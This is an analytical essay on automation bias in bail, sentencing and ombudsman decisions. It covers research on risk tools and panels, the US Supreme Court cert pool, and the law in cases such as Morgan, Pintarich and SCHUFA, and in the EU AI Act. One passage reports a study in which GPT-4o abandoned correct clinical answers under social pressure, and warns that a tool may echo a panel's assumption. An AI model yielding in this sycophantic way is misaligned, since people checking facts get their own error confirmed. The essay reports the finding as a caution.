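A tool introduced in Virginia in 2003 identifies low-risk offenders who could receive a punishment other than prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from the tool's recommendation at sentencing and that its influence fell over time. This counts against the fear that people inevitably grow more dependent on an aid as they get used to it.

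Age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would deviate from the tool. Black defendants got longer sentences, while the other characteristics were associated with more lenient ones. This is another form of selective adherence, and it shows that freedom to override a tool can introduce bias as well as correct it. In Stevenson and Doleac's rough simulation, always following the tool led to shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, but slightly more reoffending.

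Angelova and others examined how 62 judges deciding on bail overrode an algorithm. Both the judges who did better than the algorithm and those who did worse used information it lacked. The better judges used relevant information, and were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor guide to whether someone will misbehave before trial.

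Two ombudsmen could differ in the same way over the bank complaint. One might override the suggested rejection because of the letter about the customer's illness, and the other might accept it more readily because the customer had been rude on the telephone. A scheme that rewarded staff for overriding the software more often would encourage both kinds of judgement.

Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 studies that compared courts with and without risk tools. The results suggest somewhat larger effects than the trials. The tools were associated with lower rates of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and reoffending (0.85). If half of defendants would be jailed without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean that about 39% are jailed with one. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, for example because courts that adopted a tool may have been trying to jail fewer people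 anyway. They therefore rated the strength of the evidence as low.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. The first conclusion seems sound, but the second is less secure because the average can stay the same when as many decisions get worse as get better, as in the parole experiment.

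### From bail to complaints

In the trials, real officials decided real cases and signed the results, which makes them a useful check on laboratory findings. The trials suggest that experienced decision-makers are unlikely to adopt whatever outcome a computer recommends.

In the Dane County and Utah bail trials, judges read the same charges and the same officer's statement whether or not they saw the risk score, so a judge who distrusted the score could go back to that evidence. In complaints work, the software may also produce the summary and list of issues through which the ombudsman learns about the case. If the software misses a letter when making its suggestion, an ombudsman who distrusts the suggestion may go back to a summary that leaves out the same letter. The bail trials couldn't detect this kind of omission error.

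A bail score is also openly advice, unlike a label such as "payment fraud". The PSA rates every defendant on the same few measures and makes no argument, whereas a language model can write persuasive paragraphs about a particular customer and payment. Whether that makes people more likely to follow the suggestion is an open question, and research on simple scores is a poor guide to it.

Finally, researchers can check a bail decision against whether the person later came back to court, but no later event shows whether a bank should have refunded £9,000. To check its decisions, a complaints body would have to ask experienced people to decide a sample of cases afresh, and they would sometimes disagree. The Dane County method of allocation would still transfer easily, since a scheme could show staff a suggestion only for complaints with even case numbers.

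### What reduces over-reliance, and what it costs

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's suggestion is the remedy researchers have studied most closely. Agudo and colleagues describe a second experiment by Green and Chen in which participants estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Those who made their own estimate, then saw the algorithm's and revised theirs, were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's estimate first or never saw it. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar effect when people had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Participants who answered before they saw a wrong AI answer did better and followed it less often, though some still followed it.

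These results are more encouraging than Agudo's, in which the advantage of judging first disappeared once people saw the wrong rating. The studies used different tasks and answer scales, and nobody has tried the method on a sixty-page complaint. Judging first probably helps people notice when they disagree with the software, but it does not guarantee that they resolve the disagreement correctly.

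Forming a view before seeing the AI's suggestion takes time. In the Home Office pilot, staff with AI summaries saved an average of 23 minutes on each interview transcript. If they had to read the whole transcript and form a view before opening the summary, most of that saving would disappear. It would be quicker to read only the complainant's letter and the firm's reply, and write down a provisional view before looking at the suggestion. This would work for a suggested outcome but not for triage, where the label is meant to sort complaints before anyone reads them.

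Agudo and colleagues propose reversing the roles so that a person decides first, the AI checks that decision for errors, and a second person settles any disagreement. This keeps the first judgement free of the AI's influence, but disputed cases then need two people, and the body loses much of the saving in effort that led it to buy the software.

Asking reviewers to record a provisional view before they see the AI's suggestion is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people stop and think before they can accept an answer. Others include a compulsory wait and hiding the suggestion until the user asks for it. Buçinca and colleagues tested several and found that, as a group, they reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Staff who dislike a step will look for ways round it, for example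 by typing "reject" as their provisional view just to reach the suggestion.

Warnings are easier to introduce but less effective. In the cell experiment, telling people that the AI could be wrong barely changed how often they followed its errors (32% with the warning, 35% without). The warning seems to have helped more afterwards, when participants classified samples without the AI. Those who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24% of the difficult samples, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had its advice. An investigator who has used a faulty tool for months may therefore keep repeating its mistakes after the scheme switches it off, and a warning may reduce this but not prevent it.

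Explanations have had mixed results. Daish and colleagues added a chart showing how biased the AI was against an ethnic group. Agreement with the AI fell from 58.9% to 56.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also found the system harder to use, rating its usability 65 out of 100 with the chart and 73 without it.

Daish and colleagues report that the chart made decisions fairer, but chance could account for most of the improvement. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for black and white candidates was 27 points without AI, 17 with AI and 11 with AI and the chart. Participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and a gap measured over fewer decisions tends to be larger by chance. Somebody who was right 60% of the time for both groups would show an average gap of roughly 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and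 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation and concluded that the unequal numbers did not matter, but a complaints body should still wait for a repeat with equal numbers before it buys such a chart.

People may rely less on automated advice when they expect to answer to others for a decision, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. It matters what they have to answer for, because a rule like the Catalan one, which requires validation only when an official changes the rating, creates extra work only for officials who disagree with it. A scheme could instead ask investigators for one sentence of reasons whether they accept or reject the suggestion, naming a document in the file that supports their choice. At a minute each, 10,000 complaints a year would take about 167 hours. Some investigators would soon paste in the same sentence every time, so requiring them to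 name a document would probably help more than requiring the sentence.

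## Whether a panel corrects an error that all its members were shown

Most of the evidence so far concerns one person using one aid. Many quasi-judicial bodies give the decision to a panel, partly so that one member can catch what another misses. Suppose three people, rather than a single ombudsman, decide the bank complaint, and each receives the same AI summary, which leaves out the customer's letter about her illness. The closest evidence on what they would do comes from simulated cockpits, online groups, child protection teams and the US Supreme Court.

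### When three readers are better than one

Suppose each of three panel members has a 40% chance of spotting the omission. If they read the file separately and their chances of spotting it are independent, all three miss it 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time, so at least one spots it 78.4% of the time.

Extra members add nothing if they all depend on one reading. Perhaps all three read only the summary, and would suspect a gap only if its wording gave them a reason to. They then succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 40%. (If nothing in the summary hints at the letter and nobody opens the file, the chance is zero.)

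Real panels probably fall in between. Suppose the summary contains a hint half the time, and each member who sees a hint follows it up 80% of the time. Each member's overall chance is still 40%, but the panel does much worse than three separate readers.

| How the members read | At least one spots the omission | At least two spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 78% | 35% |
| From a summary that hints at it half the time | 50% | 45% |
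| All depending on one reading | 40% | 40% |

The last column matters if a panel acts only when a majority has seen the problem. For separate readers, the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35%, which is lower than for one person working alone, so separate reading is of little use to a panel that ignores a lone objector. In another 43% of cases, exactly one member has noticed the problem. The panel matches a single reader if that member persuades the others about one time in nine, and reaches 78% if the member persuades them every time.

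Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, is best known for showing that a majority of independent voters is more reliable than one voter when each is more likely to be right than wrong, and that larger groups are more reliable still. Less familiar is its implication that a majority is less reliable than one voter when each is more likely to be wrong. A panel member who has found a missing letter doesn't need to win a vote on whether it exists, because they can show colleagues the page. It is harder to persuade them that a summary is slanted or that five past decisions are unrepresentative.

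### Crews and groups with an automated aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on work with Mosier, compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in a simulated flight. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

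On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either figure. If two observers each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss only about 10%, or 0.6 out of six. The pairs showed no improvement close to that. The sums must have taken some of the co-pilot's attention, so a partner with nothing else to do might have helped more. But panel members usually have other cases to prepare too.

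A parallel study with professional pilots also found these errors in two-person crews, though it had no solo pilots for comparison. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

Students who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 on average compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor showing the word "Verify" on the screen had a clear effect, and no measure reduced omissions.

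Discussion can even increase reliance on an aid. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues asked Americans recruited online to predict whether real defendants had reoffended. For each defendant, participants saw a short profile and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program. Ninety-three people worked alone, and 92 groups of two or three discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

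| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the program's prediction | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected it when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. COMPAS was right in only about 57% of the cases the researchers selected, so following it more often added roughly as many errors as it prevented. With a better tool, following it more often would have made the groups more accurate overall, but they would still have accepted more of its mistakes.

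In the chat logs, a few groups treated the prediction as a casting vote. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." A complaints panel that did this would override a lone objector in the cases where an objection matters.

Groups did have some advantages. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for black defendants than for white ones, while the gap for groups was under two points. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the program. Groups whose members differed in how they weighed a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge followed the program less often but were no more accurate. A panel with such differences may therefore reject a tool's advice more often without being better at recognising when it is wrong.

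### What only one member knows

In the Chiang study, all members of a group saw the same profile, so nobody could contribute a fact that the others lacked. Members of a complaints panel could if they had read different parts of the file, but groups tend to discuss what all their members already know.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested whether a language model could counter this tendency. They asked 138 groups of three to choose between three job candidates. Each member had some information that the whole group had and some that no one else had, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. The model was not told which candidate was best.

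All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of the groups without the model and 56.5% of those with it. In groups where the model addressed everyone together, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without the model. Part of the improvement may simply reflect more agreement, because a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous whatever they chose.

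The model helped because someone had the missing facts. If all three panel members have read only the summary of the bank complaint, prompting will not bring out the letter. A chair could instead give each member a different third of the original file to read, and begin the meeting by asking what each found that the summary leaves out.

A field trial in an American county shows that a shared aid can improve a team's work. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five social workers who decided which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The teams could consult a risk score from 1 to 20 in a randomly selected portion of the 4,681 cases. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children in those cases, although the teams did not investigate a larger share of families overall.

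The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest they talked more about who was in the family and what had changed recently. The score used only past records, while the team also had the new allegation, and the social workers knew what information the score lacked. Panel members reading an AI summary do not know what it lacks, because it is supposed to cover everything. Grimon and Mills could not compare teams with individuals, so the tool may have been useful for reasons other than group work.

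A body that tests its panel procedure by having language models play the members will probably underestimate how often someone dissents. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), simulated groups reached identical final answers more often than the human groups they were imitating.

### The Supreme Court's shared memos

The closest human equivalent of a panel with one AI summary is the US Supreme Court's "cert pool". People who lose in a lower court can petition the Court to hear their case, and it does so if four of the nine justices agree. Since 1972, a group of justices has shared the work of reading these petitions. For each petition, one law clerk, a junior lawyer who assists a justice for about a year, writes a memo to every justice in the pool that sets out the facts, the lower court's ruling and the arguments. The memo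 now also ends with a recommendation. The pool began with five justices and had eight by 2015. A critic quoted in ABA Journal's *Clerks Avoid Getting Their DIGs In* objected that the pool leaves only "one set of eyes" on a petition.

*Seasonal Affective Disorder* (Blake, Hacker and Hopwood, 2015) reports that David Stras, a law professor and former clerk, found that clerks and the Court agreed on more than 98% of petitions. High agreement is likely even by chance, because the Court rejects nearly all petitions. In the terms from 2008 to 2012 it accepted about 1%, and two people who each picked 1% at random would agree on 98% of petitions (0.99² + 0.01²). The Court accepted more cases in the years Stras studied, but chance agreement still inflates his figure. Clerks and justices may also agree because they apply the same published criteria.

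Palmer (2001), in *The "Bermuda Triangle?"*, looked only at petitions the Court accepted. In 1984 and 1985, the clerk's memo had recommended accepting 51% of them, rejecting 24% (71 cases), and taking some other step in nearly all the rest. The five justices who formed the pool did not vote together more often after they began sharing memos. At least four of them voted together in 74% of cases before the pool began and 71% in its first years.

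Palmer concludes that the memos served mainly as summaries and did not determine which cases the Court heard. That may be too reassuring, because the justice whose papers she used had destroyed his records of rejected petitions. Her data therefore cannot include a strong petition that the Court rejected after a memo understated its merits, which is the case most like the missing letter.

In *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*, Black and Boyd tried to separate the influence of recommendations from justices' existing agreement with them by accounting for how each justice was already inclined to vote. As Blake and colleagues summarise the results, recommendations mattered under certain conditions. In borderline petitions, justices were less likely to follow a recommendation to accept if its author's politics were far from their own. The author's politics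 made no significant difference for clearly strong or weak petitions.

Blake and colleagues matched summer petitions from 1987 to 1993 with similar ones from the rest of the year. New clerks arrive in July with a few days' training and tend to recommend rejection for fear of embarrassing themselves. They were 36% less likely to recommend acceptance, and summer petitions were 16% less likely to succeed. Petitioners have little control over when they file, so this is fairly good evidence that the clerks' memos influence the outcome. It is not conclusive, because the justices consider the whole summer's petitions at one meeting (more than 1,800 in recent years) and may be harsher for that reason.

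A memo can also affect what a judge asks. *Advice from the Bench (Memo)* (Johnson, Stras and Black, 2014) found that Justice Harry Blackmun often asked lawyers questions his clerks had suggested. A panel that took its questions for the bank from an AI list of issues would be doing much the same.

### Whether AI is only another clerk

Defenders of AI summaries can reply that panels relied on staff summaries long before the software arrived. This is largely right about influence. A panel that never opened the file was already depending on one person's reading of it. A tired officer who leaves out the letter misleads all three members as much as software that leaves it out, and the calculation above is the same whoever wrote the summary.

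A tool's errors differ from people's partly in scale, as they did in triage. If one officer in ten skims the ends of letters, the office misses about 20 of 200 grievances mentioned there, but if it relies on a single tool with that fault, it misses all 200. People can share a fault too, as the new clerks did each summer, but the clerks' fault faded with experience.

When summaries come from many authors, readers can also learn whom to trust. Black, Boyd and Bryan, in *Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks on the U.S. Supreme Court's Agenda-Setting*, found that justices more readily followed a clerk's recommendation to accept a case when the clerk worked for a justice with similar politics. Blake and colleagues recount that one justice's clerks were known for slanted memos, so other clerks in the pool rechecked those cases to remove the bias. A panel that gets every summary from one tool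 has no other author to compare it with. But once somebody finds a fault in the tool, the scheme can correct it for every future file and search old files for the same mistake, which it could hardly do with an officer's habits.

A panel can question an officer, who may remember the letter or admit to having skimmed the file. Software can search the file again in seconds, and will often do better than someone's memory, but its answer may depend on who seems to be asking. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, abandoned a correct answer 1.4% of the time when told that one doctor favoured a particular wrong answer, 22% when told that three did and 24.1% when told that a review committee did. If a panel asks the tool to confirm that the file contains nothing about the customer's health, the tool could simply repeat the panel's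 assumption.

Several AI tools would not necessarily provide independent readings. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites a paper on panels of language models titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. If the models make the same mistakes, adding more of them helps much less than their number suggests.

A complaints panel could copy a safeguard from the cert pool. In each justice's office, another clerk reviews the shared memo and adds comments before the justice decides. On a panel, one member could read the whole file without the AI summary and write down what matters before the meeting. At two minutes a page, the bank file would take two hours. If that member had an 80% chance of noticing the letter, the panel would do slightly better than with three members reading separately, each with a 40% chance of noticing it, provided that the other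 two were willing to look at page 41.

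## When preparatory help becomes the decision in law

If panel members sign a decision after reading only an AI summary, it may not be their decision in law. When a statute gives someone a power to decide, that person must exercise it and may delegate it only to people the statute allows. For example, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires the Financial Ombudsman Service to decide complaints by what is, in the ombudsman's opinion, fair and reasonable. An ombudsman who signs an opinion supplied by software without forming one of their own has not done what the Act requires.

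Courts have long accepted that decision-makers need help. The leading cases on the limits of that help concern officials, in disputes over matters such as an unfit house and the cost of selling cattle, so applying them to AI requires some argument. They also concern public powers, whereas a press complaints panel gets its authority from contracts, so its own rules probably matter more than these cases.

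### What officials may do for the person who decides

The House of Lords decided *Local Government Board v Arlidge* in 1914 (reported in 1915). A London council had ordered a house closed as unfit to live in, and Arlidge appealed to the Board, a government department. An inspector held an inquiry and wrote a report, and the Board rejected the appeal without hearing Arlidge in person or showing him the report. The Lords held that this was lawful. They held that a hearing on the papers could be fair, and that a board without express instructions from Parliament had to "act honestly and by honest means".

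A body that uses AI summaries could cite this case, because the Board also relied on a document that someone else had prepared and the losing party never saw. But the inspector was an official with a duty to report honestly, and English courts now usually expect more disclosure than the House of Lords did then.

A stricter rule comes from the US Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had capped what agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner took the testimony, an acting secretary heard the oral argument, and the Secretary signed the order. The agencies alleged that he had read none of the evidence or written arguments and knew the case only from talking to his staff. The Court held that, if this was true, the agencies had not received the "full hearing" the statute required.

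Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." He used "hear" to mean considering the evidence and argument, which could be in writing. Assistants could make inquiries, an examiner could take evidence, and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it. But the officer who made the decision still had to "consider and appraise" the evidence that justified it.

The Court said *Arlidge* concerned a different sort of administrative action, and did not overrule or criticise it. Fixing rates under this statute meant taking and weighing evidence, much as a complaints panel does. A scheme whose rules require only a fair decision on the papers may owe its users less than the Secretary owed the agencies.

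On this reasoning, an AI summary of the bank complaint could count as sifting, and an ombudsman who then read the evidence could readily defend the decision. An ombudsman who read only the summary would find that harder. The Court did not say how much of a long record an official must read, so a short file and an important letter would probably count against an ombudsman who relied on the summary alone.

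Hughes also noted that if the assistant secretary had both heard the argument and made the order, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could delegate the task. Instead, the assistant secretary only heard the argument, and the Secretary took responsibility for the order without having heard it. An ombudsman who signs a decision on the basis of a summary may be in the Secretary's position, except that there is no assistant secretary to whom the ombudsman could have delegated the power.

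In his order, the Secretary stated that he had given "careful consideration" to the entire record. The Court refused to treat this as conclusive, because an official could then avoid the statute's conditions "by mere assertion". If a decision ends with a standard statement that a person reviewed all the evidence, that statement should carry no more weight.

When the case returned in 1938, the US Supreme Court held the order void because officials who had argued the government's side had drafted the findings, and the Secretary had adopted them without giving the agencies a proper chance to respond. According to the Court, the agencies' lawyers had also argued that subordinates must not sift evidence one-sidedly. Although this was their argument rather than the Court's ruling, it describes the danger of a summary that uses the bank's wording for everything in dispute.

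### Why over-reliance is hard to prove

The 1936 ruling allowed the agencies to try to prove that the Secretary had not considered the evidence. In a later round of the same dispute, a trial court let them question him about how he had reached his conclusions, how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court held that this questioning was improper because courts and administrative bodies should respect each other's independence.

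There is a practical case for this rule. In 1936 the government's lawyers warned that letting losing parties question officials about the care they took could paralyse administrative tribunals. Schemes that decide tens of thousands of complaints a year could hardly function if every customer who lost could cross-examine the ombudsman. American courts later allowed exceptions, for example where there is strong evidence of bad faith, but an ombudsman who trusts a summary too much is usually acting in good faith.

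Under the two rulings, a decision may be invalid because the official did not consider the evidence, yet the losing party generally can't ask the official whether they did. English law differs somewhat, because a public body facing judicial review (a court's check on whether it acted lawfully) must explain candidly how it reached its decision. Even so, the customer has to suspect a fault before she can start a case.

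*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) divides possible claims into simple and complex ones. In a simple claim, the decision visibly leaves out something relevant. If the ombudsman's reasons never mention the letter about the bank customer's illness, she can point to the omission, and the court need not find out whether software caused it.

In a complex claim, the claimant must show automation bias itself. Kazim and Tomlinson give the example of a triage system where every case flagged as high risk ends in a decision against the person. To show that staff relied too heavily on the flags, a claimant would need detailed data on past decisions, which public bodies may not collect or publish. Even with good data, a high rate of agreement between staff and the flags would not prove over-reliance, as the Dane County bail trial showed.

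AI drafting could make simple claims complex, because a model that has the whole file can easily write that the ombudsman has "carefully considered" the customer's letter about her illness. The reasons would then have no visible gap, even if the ombudsman had never opened the letter.

### Delegation, fettering and relevant matters

A claimant could challenge a decision that software influenced on several grounds in English administrative law, including improper delegation and fettering. Improper delegation means handing a power to someone the statute does not allow to exercise it. Fettering means keeping the power but giving up the freedom to use it differently in a particular case, for example by applying a policy without considering whether the case should be an exception.

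Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, argue that unthinking reliance on an algorithm "probably amounts to a breach" of these two principles. They associate fettering with tools that a public body builds itself and improper delegation with tools from outside developers. This distinction may not matter much to a court, since an official who accepts every suggestion has given up the same judgement whoever built the tool.

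An older English case shows how advice can become binding. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), which Kazim and Tomlinson cite, the housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to dig for minerals on certain farmland unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The court held that the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. A scheme would run a similar risk if its staff could never uphold a complaint that the software had marked for rejection.

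Failure to take account of relevant matters is a more promising ground, though a limited one. Courts generally intervene only if the official ignored a matter that the statute required them to consider, or one so obviously important that no reasonable official would ignore it. A related duty, named after the *Tameside* case of 1976, requires officials to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that over-reliance could breach this duty if it leaves the official without enough knowledge of the facts.

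The strength of each argument depends on what went wrong in the bank complaint.

| Error | Improper delegation | Fettering | Relevant matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software labels the fraud complaint as a dispute about a purchase | Arguable if the label closes the complaint without review | Arguable if staff may not change the label | Strong: nobody considers the fraud rules |
| The summary drops the frozen account | Weak: the ombudsman still decides the rest | Weak, unless staff must keep to the list of issues | Strong: a whole grievance goes unanswered |
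| The search shows five rejections and none of the 25 decisions for customers | Weak: the ombudsman chooses how to use them | Strong if the ombudsman treats them as binding | Uncertain: past decisions may not be compulsory reading |

The dropped issue gives the customer her best case, although this error looks least like a machine making the decision. She would have to show that she raised the frozen account, that it mattered, and that the ombudsman did not deal with it, but she would not have to prove that anyone deferred to the software. An English court may still refuse a remedy if the result would very probably have been much the same, but that would be hard to show when nobody had considered the grievance.

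The skewed search is harder to challenge because an ombudsman may lawfully look at five earlier decisions and give them some weight. The customer has a stronger case if the ombudsman states in the written reasons that the scheme usually rejects such complaints, because that is a factual mistake when it has upheld 25 out of 40. She would need access to the archive to discover the mistake.

A body can also misuse a correct label. Suppose the software marks a complaint as "low urgency", meaning only that it can wait, and an investigator takes this as a sign that the complaint is weak. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that a body that uses an output for a decision it was not designed to support may take an irrelevant consideration into account or make an error of fact.

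There is little case law on this. Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023 that courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias. Zerilli and colleagues looked at policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare in France, Germany, the United States, India, Australia and Canada, and found that procedural fairness questions arising from automation bias had not been a major concern in any of them.

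When a system clearly performs better than people at part of a task, Zerilli and colleagues recommend "effectively" barring staff from interfering with its output. This advice is in tension with the rule against fettering. It may be sensible for calculating interest on a refund, but it would be risky for deciding whether a complaint is serious or what is fair and reasonable, because under the law, a person should be able to reach a different view on those questions.

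### A letter that nobody had decided to send

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned a computer-generated letter that promised more than the official had intended. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest charges, and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. After speaking to him, an official entered details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter said the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 and described this "payout figure" as including interest. The official had not read the letter before it went out.

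Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him that he still owed most of the interest. He argued that the letter was a decision to cancel the interest, and that the office could not decide the matter again.

All three appeal judges thought that the letter, on its natural reading, settled the whole debt, but two of them ruled against him. They held that a decision needed both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expressed it. The official had agreed to a payment date but had reached no conclusion about cancelling the interest, so there was no decision to cancel it. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

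Justice Kerr disagreed. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when computers take over some or all of the process. In his view, a court should ask whether the act fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He compared the official to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. Letting an agency disown such a letter would create uncertainty for everyone who deals with the agency. The academic article *Deliberation and automation* also argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of the word "decision".

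The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a situation "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr was sceptical even then, and his doubts look better founded now that models write whole letters instead of filling in templates. If software wrote to tell the bank customer that her complaint had succeeded in full, when the ombudsman had meant to award half, the majority's approach might allow the scheme to withdraw the letter.

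The same approach could sometimes help a complainant. If software sent a rejection and nobody had reached any conclusion, she could argue that the scheme had not yet decided her complaint, but this would be difficult to prove. The official in *Pintarich* gave evidence about his own state of mind that helped his employer. An ombudsman who had approved a rejection without reading it would have less reason to admit it.

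The test also does little to prevent over-reliance. An ombudsman who reads a misleading summary and agrees with the suggested outcome has still gone through a mental process and reached a conclusion. The majority's definition excludes accidents, but it does not distinguish well-informed decisions from badly informed ones.

Parliaments can avoid the problem by legislating for automated decisions. Kerr mentions an Australian statute on business names under which a computer program's decision can count as the agency's own. A scheme without such a provision needs a person to decide.

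### Labels and scores that settle the matter

Most triage labels are not decisions that a court will review on their own. Under the Australian statute on judicial review, a decision must generally be final or determine the matter in practice, and an intermediate conclusion does not usually qualify (*Pintarich*). The label "payment fraud" is an intermediate conclusion, but a flag that a complaint is out of time is more likely to count as a decision if the scheme closes every flagged file.

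It is less clear what a court would do about a label that sends a complaint to a queue nobody gets to. The judges in *Pintarich* discussed a case in which two organisers applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The council had decided to refuse one permit by granting the other, though it had not expressly refused it. A complaints scheme that takes up some complaints and never gets to the rest could face a similar argument. But leaving a complaint at the back of a queue is not quite refusing it, since the scheme can say it still intends to deal with the complaint.

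Under European data protection law, whether a score counts as a decision depends on its effect. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

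The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

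A complaints scheme could face this argument if a vendor's tool scored complaints as likely or unlikely to succeed and staff rejected nearly all the low-scoring ones. The customer would still have to show that the score involved processing her personal data and that its effect on her was serious enough. The court also did not specify how often staff must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

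The reasoning in *SCHUFA* applies much less well to a summary. A summary gives no probability and recommends nothing, so the ombudsman has no obvious output to follow. The dropped grievance could harm the customer more than a score would, but the ordinary duty to consider relevant matters gives her more help with it than *SCHUFA* does. UK courts do not have to follow the ruling because it came after Britain left the EU. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is instead whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision.

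### The EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the tools themselves. It lists as high-risk those that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts. The list also covers tools that do similar work in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court).

Whether this covers an ombudsman scheme depends partly on the legal effect of its decisions. An explanatory recital in the Act refers to dispute resolution whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. A scheme like the Financial Ombudsman, whose decisions can bind the firm, would seem to qualify if it operated in the EU. The case for exclusion is stronger for a scheme that only makes recommendations. The Act also lists tools that help authorities examine asylum applications and related complaints, so tools used on those complaints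 may be covered even when the body handling them is not a judicial authority.

A tool on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision, and meets at least one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or only preparing for an assessment. In the Act's recitals, narrow procedural tasks include, for example, sorting incoming documents into categories, and preparatory tasks include indexing and searching files. The exemption does not apply to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about them.

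These examples cover much of what complaints bodies want software to do. But labels and search results can affect the outcome, as in the bank complaint, and the condition about influence should then exclude the tool from the exception. A developer who relied on the examples alone could miss this and reasonably conclude that a tool that labels complaints is exempt, because its work looks clerical.

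If the high-risk rules do apply, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements do not guarantee that they will have enough time to read a long file.

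The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules on these uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Existing law on data protection and fair procedure applies to these tools in the meantime.

### Challenges to AI-assisted decisions

An appeal court in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled a criminal conviction in October 2025 because of how the judge had used AI. The judgment still contained a chatbot's line offering a revised passage "ready to copy and paste". The court could not tell how much of the reasoning was the judge's own, and it ordered a new trial before a different judge. Colombia's Constitutional Court had already warned in ruling T-323 of 2024 that AI must not replace a judge's reasoning.

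The Argentine case concerned only drafting, and the judge may well have decided to convict before using the chatbot to write the reasons. The judgment still did not stand, because an appeal court uses written reasons to check what the judge decided and why. The evidence was a line the judge had carelessly left in the text. If the judge had deleted it, the defendant might never have known about the chatbot.

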